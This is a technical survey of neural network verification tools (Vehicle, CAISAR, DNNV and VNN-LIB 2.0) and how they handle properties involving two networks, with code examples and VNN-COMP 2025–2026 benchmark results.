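Specifications can be over 300 lines long, so the error message "this formula is non-linear" is not very helpful. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, explain that Vehicle uses its type checker to look for the cause. After the normal check, the type checker goes through the specification again under rules that track linearity and quantifiers instead of array sizes, and records how it reached its conclusion. If a helper function multiplies two variables and a property uses that function much later, the compiler can use this record to point to the multiplication.

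### How far to trust the translation

A mistake in the compiler could make a verifier prove the wrong property. Counterexamples are fairly safe because anyone can check them by evaluating the original formula on the returned values, but an "unsatisfiable" answer can't be checked this way.

Daggitt and colleagues argue informally that the algorithm is correct. Nearly every step replaces part of a formula with an equivalent part, so readers can check each of these steps by itself. The exception is the step that handles network applications, which moves an equality such as $U = x$ from its original place to the top of the query. For example, in "the detector fires on $x$ or the controller brakes on $x$", $U = x$ comes from the first alternative but then applies to both. This is harmless because $U$ is a new variable, so it can take the value $x$ without affecting anything else, even if only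 the second alternative is true.

They leave a formal proof to future work. The 2025 Vehicle paper does report a soundness proof in Agda for the translation to queries, but that proof was incomplete in March 2025. At that time, the README of Vehicle's formalisation described a proof for "Mini Vehicle", a core subset with higher-order functions, linear expressions and `if`, and listed quantifiers and uninterpreted functions as still missing. (An uninterpreted function has a type but no definition, which is how a specification treats a network.) So the proof covered the simplification of helper functions, but not the replacement of network applications or the elimination of user variables. The developers may have extended it since.

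A complete proof would also need an exact definition of what VNN-LIB queries mean, which Roy and colleagues now provide.

Until someone writes that proof, a user who exports a verified property to a theorem prover has to trust the compiler as well as the verifier. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper, but consider the risk of a mismatch in meaning low because the language is much smaller than a theorem prover's logic.

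#### Rounding

The algorithm is also supposed to work for any kind of number, including floating-point numbers, provided the equation solver is correct for that kind. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a network receives $X = x + 1$ and the formula requires $x > 0$. Over the real numbers, the solution is $x = X - 1$, so the requirement becomes $X > 1$.

This loses solutions in `float32`. If $x = 2^{-30}$, then $x + 1$ rounds to exactly 1. The original formula allows this $x$, so the network can receive 1, but the condition $X > 1$ excludes that input. A solver that is correct for `float32` would have to reject this equation or return a more complicated answer, and the same is true of most conversions between units. Vehicle avoids the problem by treating all numbers as real, so its proofs have the same gap between real and floating-point arithmetic as any other real-valued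 proof.

### Compile times

Daggitt and colleagues timed the compiler on an Intel Core i7-1165G7, a laptop processor, with 32 GB of memory. They compiled each specification ten times, took the mean and subtracted the time for type checking.

Compiling all ten ACAS Xu properties took 0.470 seconds and produced 42 queries. These networks have only five inputs, so this measures how the compiler handles a long specification. To test larger inputs, Daggitt and colleagues varied the number of inputs from 100 to 6,000 for a robustness property and a monotonicity property. Compile time grew linearly for both. No compiler could achieve slower than linear growth, because the number of assertions it has to write also grows linearly.

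They then repeated the robustness test with a version of the compiler that always splits arrays into elements. Compile time quickly became impractical, even for relatively small networks, because this version may have to solve for every pixel separately. In their worst-case analysis, a 28 × 28 image takes about 800 calls to the equation solver, and each call may have to go through all 784 pixels. That makes more than 600,000 steps, compared with 784 when one equation solves for the whole image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the worst case is about 23 billion steps.

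The range up to 6,000 inputs includes handwritten digits and 32 × 32 colour images, which have 3,072 inputs. A 224 × 224 colour image has 25 times as many inputs as the largest case. The monotonicity property applies one network twice, but none of the three specifications contains two different networks or a chain. The algorithm handles those cases in much the same way, so there's no obvious reason to expect worse results, but the paper doesn't report any results for them.

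These times don't include running a verifier, which can take hours or days according to Vehicle's manual, so the half second spent on compilation hardly matters for large networks.

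## CAISAR and DNNV: one specification for many verifiers

Vehicle itself can run only one verifier, Marabou. CAISAR and DNNV let a user write a property once and then choose from a list of verifiers. CAISAR, which the French research institute CEA List first released in July 2022, supports nine tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum and PyRAT. DNNV, from the University of Virginia, supported 13 tools in 2021. Most of these tools take a single network as input, so a property of two networks has to become a property of one before they can check it.

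### Models as functions in WhyML

CAISAR extends Why3, a platform for proving ordinary programs correct. Why3 generates the formulas that must be true for a program to meet its specification and sends them to the provers the user has installed. Its language, WhyML, has types, functions and quantifiers. CAISAR adds operations for machine learning: `Model.read_model` loads a model from a file, `m @@ v` applies model `m` to vector `v`, and `v[i]` is the element of `v` at index `i`. A model is a pure function, so applying it has no side effects and the same input always gives the same output.

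Alberti and colleagues published two goals that involve two networks. The first, "sequencing", feeds one network's output into another. With shorter names and a few misprints corrected, it looks like this:

```
goal sequencing:
  let first   = Model.read_model "first.onnx" in
  let second  = Model.read_model "second.onnx" in
  let samples = Dataset.read_dataset "samples.csv" in
  let eps = (0.125:t) in
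  CSV.forall_ samples (fun label x ->
    forall x'.
      has_length x' (length x) ->
      FeatureVector.valid feature_bounds x' ->
      let change = x' - x in
      ClassRobustVector.bounded_by_epsilon change eps ->
      let middle = first @@ x' in
      let scores = second @@ middle in
      forall j. Label.valid label_bounds j -> j <> label ->
        scores[label] .>= scores[j])
```

The first four lines after the name load the two networks and a labelled dataset, and set the size of the allowed change. `CSV.forall_` applies the rest to every sample `x` and its label. The variable `x'` ranges over all vectors of the same length as `x`, and the next conditions keep its elements within their normal range and within `eps` of the original. The file defines `feature_bounds` and `label_bounds` elsewhere. The two lines with `@@` form the chain. The last two lines require the correct label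 to score at least as high as every other label. A dot before an operator, as in `.>=`, marks floating-point arithmetic.

This is local robustness for a pair of networks, except that the label comes from the dataset rather than from the networks' own answer. The goal therefore also requires the pair to classify the unchanged sample correctly. One misclassified sample in the file makes the whole goal false, even if the networks are robust around every sample.

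The second goal, "equality_up_to_delta", compares two networks on the same input:

```
goal equality_up_to_delta:
  let original   = Model.read_model "original.onnx" in
  let compressed = Model.read_model "compressed.onnx" in
  let delta = (0.125:t) in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 5 ->
    (forall i. 0 <= i < Vector.length x ->
       0.0 .<= x[i] .<= 1.0) ->
    let y = original @@ x in
    let z = compressed @@ x in
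    y[0] .- z[0] .<= delta
```

The specification loads the networks and sets the tolerance. Its goal then applies both networks to any vector of five numbers between 0 and 1 and compares their first outputs.

The last line is weaker than the goal's name suggests, because it limits the difference in only one direction and only for the first output. If the original returns 0.1 and the compressed network returns 0.9, the difference is −0.8, which is less than `delta`, so the goal allows it. In the paper's prose, every output has to agree to within 0.01 in both directions. To check that property, a user who copies the goal would need to add the missing lower limit, `.- delta .<= y[0] .- z[0]`, and repeat both limits for the other outputs.

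The prose also gives 0.01 for `eps` in the sequencing goal, where the code has 0.125. A computer can store 0.125 (one eighth) without rounding, but not 0.01, which may explain the difference. In the paper's ACAS Xu example, the constant 373.94992 appears as 373.9499200000000200816430151462554931640625, the exact value of the nearest double-precision number.

The detector and controller fit the same style:

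```
goal brakes_when_detected:
  let detector   = Model.read_model "detector.onnx" in
  let controller = Model.read_model "controller.onnx" in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 ->
    (forall i. 0 <= i < Vector.length x ->
       0.0 .<= x[i] .<= 1.0) ->
    let d = detector @@ x in
    let c = controller @@ x in
    d[0] .>= (0.5:t) -> c[0] .>= (0.5:t)
```

As in Vehicle, both networks receive the same `x` and the user doesn't have to negate the property. But the user specifies the length of `x` as a condition in the formula, not as part of a network's type. Since version 2.0, omitting this condition produces an error message with instructions to add it.

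### Moving the specification into the network

CAISAR sends most neural network verifiers a query in the first version of VNN-LIB, which covers only one network and cannot describe calculations on the inputs before they reach the network. CAISAR avoids both limits by generating a new ONNX file that contains the networks and part of the formula.

It starts by evaluating whatever it can. It reads the files, replaces the vector `x` with separate variables for its elements, and writes out each "for all `i`" as a list of conditions. The last two steps require the length of every vector.

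Next, CAISAR looks through the formula for terms that VNN-LIB can't express. It stores every model as a graph of operations, called the Neural Intermediate Representation, and tries to build each of these terms as a graph too. An application such as `original @@ x` becomes a copy of that network's graph. Selecting an element becomes a node of the ONNX type Gather, and assembling a vector from elements becomes a Concat node. CAISAR then replaces the term in the formula with an output of the new graph.

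For the comparison of two networks, the result is

```
              +-- original ---- element 0 --+
x_0 ... x_4 --+                             +-- subtract -- Y_0
              +-- compressed -- element 0 --+
```

and the query only has to limit the five inputs and look for a violation:

```
(assert (> Y_0 0.125))
```

The output of the rounded one-neuron controller from the discussion of VNN-LIB 2.0 never differs from the original's by more than 0.03, so this query and the one for the other direction would both be unsatisfiable.

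For the braking goal, which doesn't need a subtraction, CAISAR generates the merged network file that a user of VNN-LIB 1.0 would have to build by hand, with one shared input and two outputs. It also writes the query, so the user no longer has to keep track of which output belongs to the controller. For the sequencing goal, CAISAR connects the first network's output to the second network's input, and the paper describes the same method for chains of any length.

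#### Unit conversions

The same technique handles inputs in real-world units. In the ACAS Xu example, one WhyML function normalises the inputs and another converts the output back. The property can then keep its limit of 1,500 on the "clear of conflict" score, which is about 3.991 on the network's own scale. CAISAR adds both conversions to the generated network, as operations before the first layer and after the last.

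Vehicle's compiler does not change the network. It solves equations, which can fail when a transformation loses information, as averaging two pixels does. CAISAR does not need to solve equations because it generates a network that takes the two pixels as inputs and includes the averaging in its graph. The drawback, as usual with merging, is that the verified file is no longer the deployed one.

#### Which formulas this covers

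When its developers announced version 2.0 in June 2024, users could already write multi-network goals in CAISAR's language, but "translating such specifications to actual prover queries was not possible". According to the release notes in *package caisar* (2025), CAISAR's page in the OCaml package index, CAISAR can now translate these goals "within particular patterns".

The documented patterns are networks that share an input, networks in a chain, and linear arithmetic on the inputs and outputs, including selecting and assembling vector elements. Alberti and colleagues left out less common ONNX operations because the verifier has to support every operation that CAISAR inserts. They expect the list to be easy to extend.

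Before version 2.0, CAISAR couldn't turn any multi-network goal into a query for a single-network verifier. It still can't do so for goals outside these patterns, even when they are correct WhyML. One example would be a limit on the straight-line distance between two networks' outputs, since it needs squares. The bank's guarantee to refused applicants is another. An author can write it in WhyML, which has both quantifiers, but no VNN-LIB query can express it. CAISAR can also translate networks into SMT-LIB for the general-purpose solvers Z3, CVC5 and Alt-Ergo, which accept richer formulas, but the published experiments with two networks don't use this translation.

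Later releases extended the language in several ways that matter here:

- Version 3.0 (January 2025) added four more ONNX operations to the SMT-LIB translation.
- Version 4.0 (June 2025) added quantised networks, double-precision networks and subtraction of whole vectors. It also added support for the length of a network's output, so a goal can compare two complete output vectors without listing their elements.
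- Version 5.0 (December 2025) added global robustness.

CAISAR 5.0 is the first version whose release notes mention a property that applies one network twice, assuming the property they name is the usual one with two unknown inputs. The notes don't mention fairness or monotonicity. Version 6.0 has since appeared in OCaml's package index.

The option `--onnx-out-dir`, also new in version 2.0, saves the generated networks to a folder, and users can open them in a graph viewer to see what CAISAR added. It is worth checking them for any important property, because a proof about a wrongly generated network would not show that the property holds for the real ones.

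### What the evaluation found

Alberti and colleagues presented their paper at the iFM conference in Paris in November 2025. Its evaluation has three parts, and only the last concerns several networks.

#### Ten aircraft properties in two forms

The first experiment checked ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network, in two forms. One form used limits that were already normalised. The other used the original units, and CAISAR added the conversions to the network. The two forms should give the same answers, so comparing them tests the graph rewriting. Each reported time is an average of three runs.

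The verifier nnenum performed best. It gave a verdict on all ten normalised properties. In the other form, it gave the same verdicts on eight and crashed on two because of a known bug in how it reads ONNX files.

PyRAT, which also comes from CEA List, proved six normalised properties but only two of the rewritten ones. It timed out on the other four, including one it had proved in 12 seconds in normalised form, but it never gave a contradictory answer. Alberti and colleagues write that the rewriting left PyRAT's results unchanged with moderate overhead, which doesn't match the timeouts in their own table. The published scripts use a different PyRAT configuration for each form, which may explain part of the slowdown.

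More worryingly, Marabou proved properties 4, 5 and 9 in the normalised form but reported counterexamples to all three in the rewritten form within about five seconds. By the original specification there should be none, and nnenum proved all three properties in both forms. The paper suggests that mismatched number formats may be the cause, since CAISAR writes its constants in double precision and the networks use single precision, but it leaves the question open. Running the original network on Marabou's counterexamples, with the conversions done separately, would show whether they are real.

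#### A support vector machine as a network

The second experiment used a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that compares an input with selected training examples. CAISAR can rewrite an SVM as the same kind of graph as a neural network, so neural network verifiers can check it. On ten images of handwritten digits, PyRAT gave the same answers as SAVer, a verifier built for SVMs, but took about 20 seconds per image, compared with about 0.05 seconds for SAVer.

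For properties that involve several models, the translation matters more than the speed. WhyML's `Model` type covers both SVMs and neural networks, so a braking property could in principle combine an SVM detector with a neural network controller.

#### Two networks

The third experiment ran the two published goals. Each verifier had an hour for the sequencing goal:

| Verifier | Result for "sequencing" |
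|---|---|
| Marabou (Python interface) | Invalid |
| nnenum | Timeout |
| PyRAT | Timeout |

Alberti and colleagues say that Marabou "most likely" found a counterexample. They don't report the input, so this could be a real failure of robustness or a sample that the networks misclassify even when it is unchanged. The counterexample would also need checking, given Marabou's behaviour on the rewritten aircraft properties. Marabou's ordinary command-line version couldn't run the goal because it lacks some of the ONNX operations in the generated chain.

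Every verifier timed out on equality_up_to_delta. The evaluation shows that CAISAR can pass two-network properties to existing verifiers, but it includes no proof of such a property. The prototype for NESAL did produce 50 proofs, although they were probably vacuous.

Two of the verifiers also had to be patched. The patches are in *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the software package for repeating the experiments. Before the patches, Marabou required all inputs to have the same shape, and nnenum did not allow a network's input to appear more than once in the graph. nnenum's restriction would rule out any merged network in which a detector and a controller read the same image. According to the package's documentation, the patches "somewhat" contradict the claim that CAISAR works with provers as they are, but they only change how the tools read their input. The developers were preparing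 to propose both changes to the tools' maintainers.

### DNNV: properties as Python code

*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) addresses a more basic problem, which is that nearly every verifier at the time had its own format for properties. Some had the properties built into their source code. To check a new property with the verifier Neurify, a user had to write code and recompile the program.

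DNNV's property language, DNNP, is embedded in Python. A specification consists of imports, definitions and one formula at the end. Because it is Python, an author can load a dataset with the same code that prepared it for training. The braking property would be:

```
from dnnv.properties import *

detector = Network("detector")
controller = Network("controller")

Forall(
    x,
    Implies(
        And(0 <= x <= 1, detector(x) >= 0.5),
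        controller(x) >= 0.5,
    ),
)
```

The names in quotation marks link the networks to ONNX files that the user supplies on the command line. The published grammar does not forbid naming two networks in one specification file. DNNV's *Introduction to DNNP* specifies that all networks with the same name refer to the same model, a rule that would be pointless if a specification file could name only one network.

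Whether DNNV can check this property is another matter. The introduction limits support to "universally quantified properties over a single network input variable". That clearly excludes fairness and monotonicity, which need two unknown inputs. The braking property has only one, `x`, so the wording alone doesn't exclude it. But the translation that Shriver and colleagues describe starts from one network $N$ and a property of the form

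$$\forall x.\ \varphi_X(x) \rightarrow \varphi_Y(N(x)),$$

which has no place for a second network. The safe way to check the braking property is to merge the two files beforehand and write a property of the result.

#### Joining networks in the specification

DNNV does support one of the four multi-network patterns directly. DNNV's *Networks*, another page of the documentation, describes a `compose` operation that feeds one network's output into another:

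```
generator = Network("generator")
classifier = Network("classifier")
N = classifier.compose(generator)

Forall(z, Implies(-1 <= z <= 1, argmax(N(z)) == 3))
```

The author has to join the networks first, because DNNV can apply a network only to a plain variable or to known values. An expression like `classifier(generator(z))` is therefore not allowed. The documentation suggests `compose` for the generative networks with which Toledo and colleagues restricted the inputs of a clothing classifier. (Its own example gives both networks the name "Ni", which would make them the same model.)

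A property can also use part of a network. For example, `N[:3]` keeps only the first few operations, so the property can refer to values inside the network without a separate ONNX file.

#### A suffix that detects violations

DNNV also moves part of the property into the network, and it did so three years before CAISAR 2.0. Some verifiers can check only whether one output is larger than another. To use them for other properties, DNNV negates the property and splits it into alternatives, each a list of linear inequalities. For each alternative it separates the conditions on the inputs from those on the outputs, and writes the latter as $a_i \cdot y \le b_i$, where $y$ is the network's output. It then adds two layers that compute

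$$s(y) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot y - b_i).$$

Each term is zero if its inequality holds and positive otherwise, so the sum is zero exactly when all the inequalities hold, that is, when the output violates the original property. The verifier only has to show that $s(N(x)) > 0$ for every permitted input.

Take the merged detector and controller, with the controller's output as $y_0$ and the detector's as $y_1$. A violation means $y_1 \ge 0.5$ and $y_0 < 0.5$. The method needs "at most" in place of "less than", so DNNV replaces the second limit with $b$, the largest number below 0.5 that the computer can represent. The suffix is

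$$s(y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_0 - b).$$

At the input $(0.5, 1)$, the detector returns 0.5 and the controller returns 1, so the sum is just over 0.5 and there is no violation. If braking required 1.2, the second term would be zero as well, and a verifier could return this input as a counterexample. DNNV then runs the network on the counterexample to confirm that it violates the property.

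Shriver and colleagues measured the benefit of DNNV by checking which of 13 verifiers could run on each of the 19 benchmarks they collected. Of the 223 possible combinations, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 worked with it. A combination counted as working if the verifier could run, even if it didn't reach an answer. Each benchmark contained only properties of a single network.

### Do these languages allow several networks?

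In their paper on compiling Vehicle specifications, Daggitt and colleagues say that a specification in CAISAR or DNNV can contain only one application of one network. But CAISAR's own paper and release notes include specifications with two network applications.

Much of the conflict arises because the comparison cites CAISAR's first paper, from 2022, when CAISAR could not yet pass goals involving several networks to a verifier. Version 2.0 added this ability in June 2024, but the current version of the Vehicle paper doesn't account for it, even though it cites the VNN-LIB website as of December 2025. Even for 2022, the statement is accurate only about what CAISAR could verify, because its developers say the language already allowed several networks.

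The rest of the conflict disappears once the formula that an author writes is separated from the problem that a verifier receives:

| Tool | What an author may write | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| CAISAR before 2.0 | Several networks in one goal | No query for such goals |
| CAISAR since 2.0 | Several networks in one goal | One generated network, if the goal fits the supported patterns |
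| DNNV | Several named networks, but only one unknown input | One network, which may be a chain of two |

The comparison is nearly right for DNNV, except for `compose` and for applying a network to known inputs, such as the original image in a robustness property.

Daggitt and colleagues also write that specifications in these tools generally can't include normalisation. This is fair for DNNV but out of date for CAISAR, whose ACAS Xu specification includes it. In the ACAS Xu specification in DNNV's *Examples*, the limits start in real units, but the user has to normalise them in Python and then write the formula about an `x` that is already in the network's units. This works for simple ranges. The user would have to convert by hand a condition that relates two measurements, such as one aircraft being faster than the other, because the network scales the two speeds differently.

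## Which verifiers accept queries about several networks

CAISAR merges networks because most of the verifiers it calls accept only one. By July 2026, some verifiers no longer needed networks to be merged. Five tools at VNN-COMP 2026 solved cases from benchmarks that very probably involve two networks or apply one network twice, and PyRAT's developers state that it accepts several networks. For other verifiers, such as NeVer2, the documented command still takes one network file and one property file.

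### Conforming to VNN-LIB 2.0 while refusing a second network

A verifier can follow the VNN-LIB 2.0 standard and still reject the stop-sign query. Roy and colleagues explain that a tool can use the `supports` command to report that it takes only single-network queries, and it then doesn't have to accept a query with two network declarations. It can opt out of supporting hidden layers and non-linear arithmetic in the same way. Developers can therefore move an older tool to the new format first and add the harder features later or not at all.

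Users can't tell from "supports VNN-LIB 2.0" in a tool's description whether the tool will accept a detector and a controller in one query.

The standard also defines named subsets of the query language, which Daggitt compares to the logics and theories of SMT-LIB. Verifiers and other programs can use them to describe capabilities in the same terms. For example, a program like Vehicle or CAISAR that has to check the braking property could first run `supports` to find out whether the verifier accepts several networks. If it does, the program sends a query with two declarations and both ONNX files. Otherwise, the program merges the files or chooses another verifier. Without the command, someone has to maintain a list of what each version of each tool accepts, and such lists go out of date, as the published comparison of Vehicle with CAISAR did.

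The VNN-LIB project has started to collect the answers in one place. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* has a directory for each release of each registered verifier. Its scripts install the verifier, run `supports`, save the answer and delete the installation. Developers register a tool by proposing a change to the repository, and an automatic comment then shows them exactly what the database will record. Users can search the records with a program called `vnnfilter`:

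```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

In this example from the documentation, the user searches for verifiers that support a certain kind of arithmetic (presumably polynomials) and convolution, an operation common in image networks. The program filters only by the criteria the user specifies, so a verifier it returns here may accept only one network.

The documentation for version 0.1.1 names no registered verifier and doesn't mention the number of networks, so it doesn't show whether any particular tool accepts queries about several networks. The competition results and the tools' own documentation provide more information.

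### VNN-COMP 2025: one network file per case

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a property, a network and a time limit. Each team had to supply a script that ran its tool on one network file and one specification file. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and the specifications used the first version of VNN-LIB.

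Anyone who wanted to submit a property of two networks therefore had to merge them first. The results don't show whether any of the seven ranked tools accepted several networks, because no case supplied more than one.

Version 2.0 came slightly too late to change this. The organisers presented the results on 22 July 2025, and on 31 July Daggitt asked vnn-list, the field's mailing list, for comments on the draft.

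### VNN-COMP 2026: two benchmarks about pairs

The VNN-COMP organisers began promoting the new format soon after its release. The competition's website lists a January 2026 session in Singapore that covered both versions of VNN-LIB as benchmark formats. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) lists deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for tools. Developers thus had about six and a half months after the standard's release to support it.

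All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both 1.0 and 2.0 versions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools could handle most of the 2.0 files and switched to the 1.0 file when the 2.0 file contained something they didn't recognise. A tool could therefore score highly on a regular benchmark without having read the 2.0 query.

Four of the six extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0, so there was no earlier version to use instead. Two of these, one on adaptive cruise control and one on a model called "smart turn", list a single network each. The other two are the ACAS Xu benchmarks isomorphic_acasxu_2026, which lists 50 networks, and monotonic_acasxu_2026, which lists 31.

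Ladner and colleagues published the results before they had received descriptions of these benchmarks, so their paper doesn't directly state whether the queries declared two networks. But the benchmarks' names match the VNN-LIB 2.0 statement `isomorphic-to` and a standard use of `equal-to`. Very probably, each query in the first benchmark compares two versions of an aircraft network, and each query in the second applies one network to two inputs. The 2026 rules still describe a case as having one network file, as in 2025, and don't specify how the scripts passed a second one.

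Each benchmark had 50 cases, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per case. Five tools solved at least one case:

| Tool | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: counterexamples | Monotonic: proofs | Monotonic: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | None listed | None listed | 0 | 50 |

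None of these tools received a penalty for a wrong answer on either benchmark. Vibecheck's two developers at Stony Brook University built it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second overall in both tracks.

#### What the two benchmarks test

The isomorphic benchmark is the better evidence because most of its cases need a proof. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 cases. If the queries are what their names suggest, it produced non-trivial proofs about pairs of networks, which neither the NESAL prototype nor CAISAR's evaluation clearly achieved. The networks are small, though, with five inputs and 300 neurons each.

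In the monotonic benchmark, every property is false. To solve a case, a tool only has to read the query and find two suitable inputs, and random sampling may be enough for that. Suppose that 1% of the permitted pairs violate monotonicity. Then the chance that 500 random pairs include at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, runs this kind of search first and uses its proof methods only if the search fails. Its 50 counterexamples show that it could interpret the queries, but not that it can prove anything about two applications of a network. The results list no solved case for it in the isomorphic benchmark.

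The results for n2v, a Python successor to NNV, show why support for the format and support for several networks need separate evidence. n2v solved 39 of the 50 cruise-control cases, which existed only in version 2.0, so it can read the new format. Its team entered it for all benchmarks, but it doesn't appear in the results of either ACAS Xu benchmark in the extended track. The results leave out any tool that timed out on every case, so n2v may have rejected the queries, or it may have accepted them and run out of time.

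The results also provide no information about the `supports` command, because the organisers ran the tools through the competition's own scripts. They hope to move to the standard's command-line interface next year.

#### Keeping two networks related

Accepting two network declarations helps little if the verifier analyses each network separately. For the braking property, separate output ranges would allow the detector to fire while the controller returns 0, even if no single image causes both, so the verifier has to account for the fact that both outputs come from the same image.

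PyRAT's team credits its "relational zonotopic domains" for its ability to handle relations between inputs and networks. A zonotope is a set in which every quantity is a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For the two pixels, this gives

$$x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5e_2.$$

Take the controller with weights 2.03 and 0.98 and its compressed version with weights 2 and 1. The sums that enter their ReLUs are

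$$0.505 + 1.015e_1 + 0.49e_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 + e_1 + 0.5e_2.$$

Both contain the same $e_1$ and $e_2$, so a verifier can subtract them:

$$0.005 + 0.015e_1 - 0.01e_2.$$

This gives the same tight bound as before, from −0.02 to 0.03. If the verifier gave each network its own unknowns, nothing would cancel in the subtraction, and the bound would be about a hundred times looser.

Larger networks are harder because a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative doesn't fit this form exactly. For each such ReLU, the verifier has to add a new unknown for the error or split the problem into cases. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes, and Vibecheck combines them with several other methods.

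#### Merged files still work with more tools

Several verifiers that solved no case in the two ACAS Xu benchmarks did well on merged networks. Six tools solved all 72 cases in the benchmark that joins a digit classifier to a network that distorts handwritten digits, each with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The six included n2v and NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University that entered only the regular track. On LinearizeNN, whose networks also join an image generator to a controller, nine tools solved all 60 cases, including nnenum.

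The numbers show that someone who can merge their networks has more tools to choose from, but they don't show that merging makes verification easier, because these benchmarks differ in difficulty.

Merging can also take place inside a verifier, where the user doesn't see it. Agate, written by David Shriver of the DNNV team, combines an ONNX model and a VNN-LIB 2.0 query into a single new model and then searches for an input that satisfies it. A tool built like this could accept several networks from the user and still analyse only one. (Agate itself entered neither of the two ACAS Xu benchmarks about pairs, and a late bug ruined its counterexamples in the others.)

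### Marabou since 2022

Marabou is absent from the 2025 and 2026 rankings, but it still matters because it is the only verifier that Vehicle can run directly. In 2022, the standard version took one network per query, so Xie and colleagues had to extend it for NESAL. In 2025, CAISAR still gave Marabou a chain of two networks as a single merged file.

The 2026 tutorial for Marabou describes two interfaces. One takes an ONNX file and a VNN-LIB file and accepts only one network, so the user has to merge the networks first. The other lets the user build a query in Python from variables and constraints, which don't all have to come from the same network. A user could add the detector's neurons, then the controller's, and then set their inputs equal. Xie and colleagues needed no substantial changes to Marabou's core for this, so it should work in the standard version too. The user would have to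 keep track of which variables belong to which network, which NSV did automatically.

Marabou has gained more convenient interfaces since 2022, but its documented file interface still takes a single network. Vehicle users whose property refers to two networks may therefore need to run another verifier themselves.

### The other verifiers' own documentation

PyRAT is the clearest example. Its team's description in the 2025 competition paper doesn't mention queries about several networks. In 2026, the team wrote that it had extended PyRAT to support VNN-LIB 2.0, including queries with multiple inputs and multiple networks. The results support this, since PyRAT solved 90 of 100 cases across the two ACAS Xu benchmarks about pairs. PyRAT is closed-source, but researchers can get a free academic licence.

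α,β-CROWN solved all 100 cases, although its team doesn't mention several networks or VNN-LIB 2.0 when describing it. The team does say that the verifier handles general computation graphs, which merged files require. The team publishes the competition version separately and asks people to use it only to reproduce the results. They recommend the main version for any other purpose, but it is unclear from the competition whether that version accepts the same queries.

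NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* shows how to import an ONNX file into MATLAB and convert it to an NNV network, one file at a time. NNV calculates the set of outputs a network can produce from a set of inputs. If one network feeds into another, a MATLAB user should therefore be able to calculate the first network's output set and use it as the second's input set. This wouldn't be enough for the braking property, where the two outputs have to stay linked to the same image.

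NeVer2 has the simplest interface. According to NeVer2's *Command-line interface*, the command for a single case is

```
python never2_launcher.py [-o OUTPUT] [-t TIMEOUT] model.onnx property.vnnlib {sslp|ssbp}
```

The last argument selects one of two algorithms. A second script reads a list of cases from a spreadsheet file but checks each case separately, so it can't relate one network to another. To check a multi-network property with these scripts, a user has to merge the networks first. NeVer2 isn't among the tools ranked in 2025 or 2026.

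| Verifier | Version or document, and date | Several networks given directly? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Tutorial, 2026 | Not with ONNX and VNN-LIB files | Build the query in Python, or merge |
| α,β-CROWN | Competition version, July 2026 | Very probably, judging by its results; its description doesn't say | Merge |
| NNV | Competition version, July 2026; undated guide | Probably for one network applied twice, judging by its results; the guide shows one file at a time | Pass output sets along a chain in MATLAB, or merge |
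| PyRAT | Competition version, July 2026 | Yes, in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query | Merge |
| NeVer2 | Undated guide | No, the command takes one network file | Merge |

### Promised support

In May 2026, Roy and colleagues wrote that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to supporting VNN-LIB 2.0, but they didn't name the teams. A tool can conform to the standard without accepting queries about several networks, so the commitment doesn't necessarily cover such queries.

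Daggitt announced in December 2025 that he planned to send a team of students to help developers upgrade their verifiers. He describes an upgrade as three steps: add one of the new parsing libraries, update the code that reads the property, and support the new command-line format. A developer could complete all three without adding support for reasoning about a second network. There is no public list of the tools the students upgraded, if the plan went ahead.

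The one-neuron detector and controller provide a quick test for a tool whose documentation is unclear. With a braking threshold of 0.5, the tool should return "unsatisfiable". With a threshold of 1.2, it should find a counterexample such as $(0.5, 1)$. If it returns a counterexample at 0.5 in which the detector and controller receive different images, it parsed both declarations but did not enforce the equalities between them.
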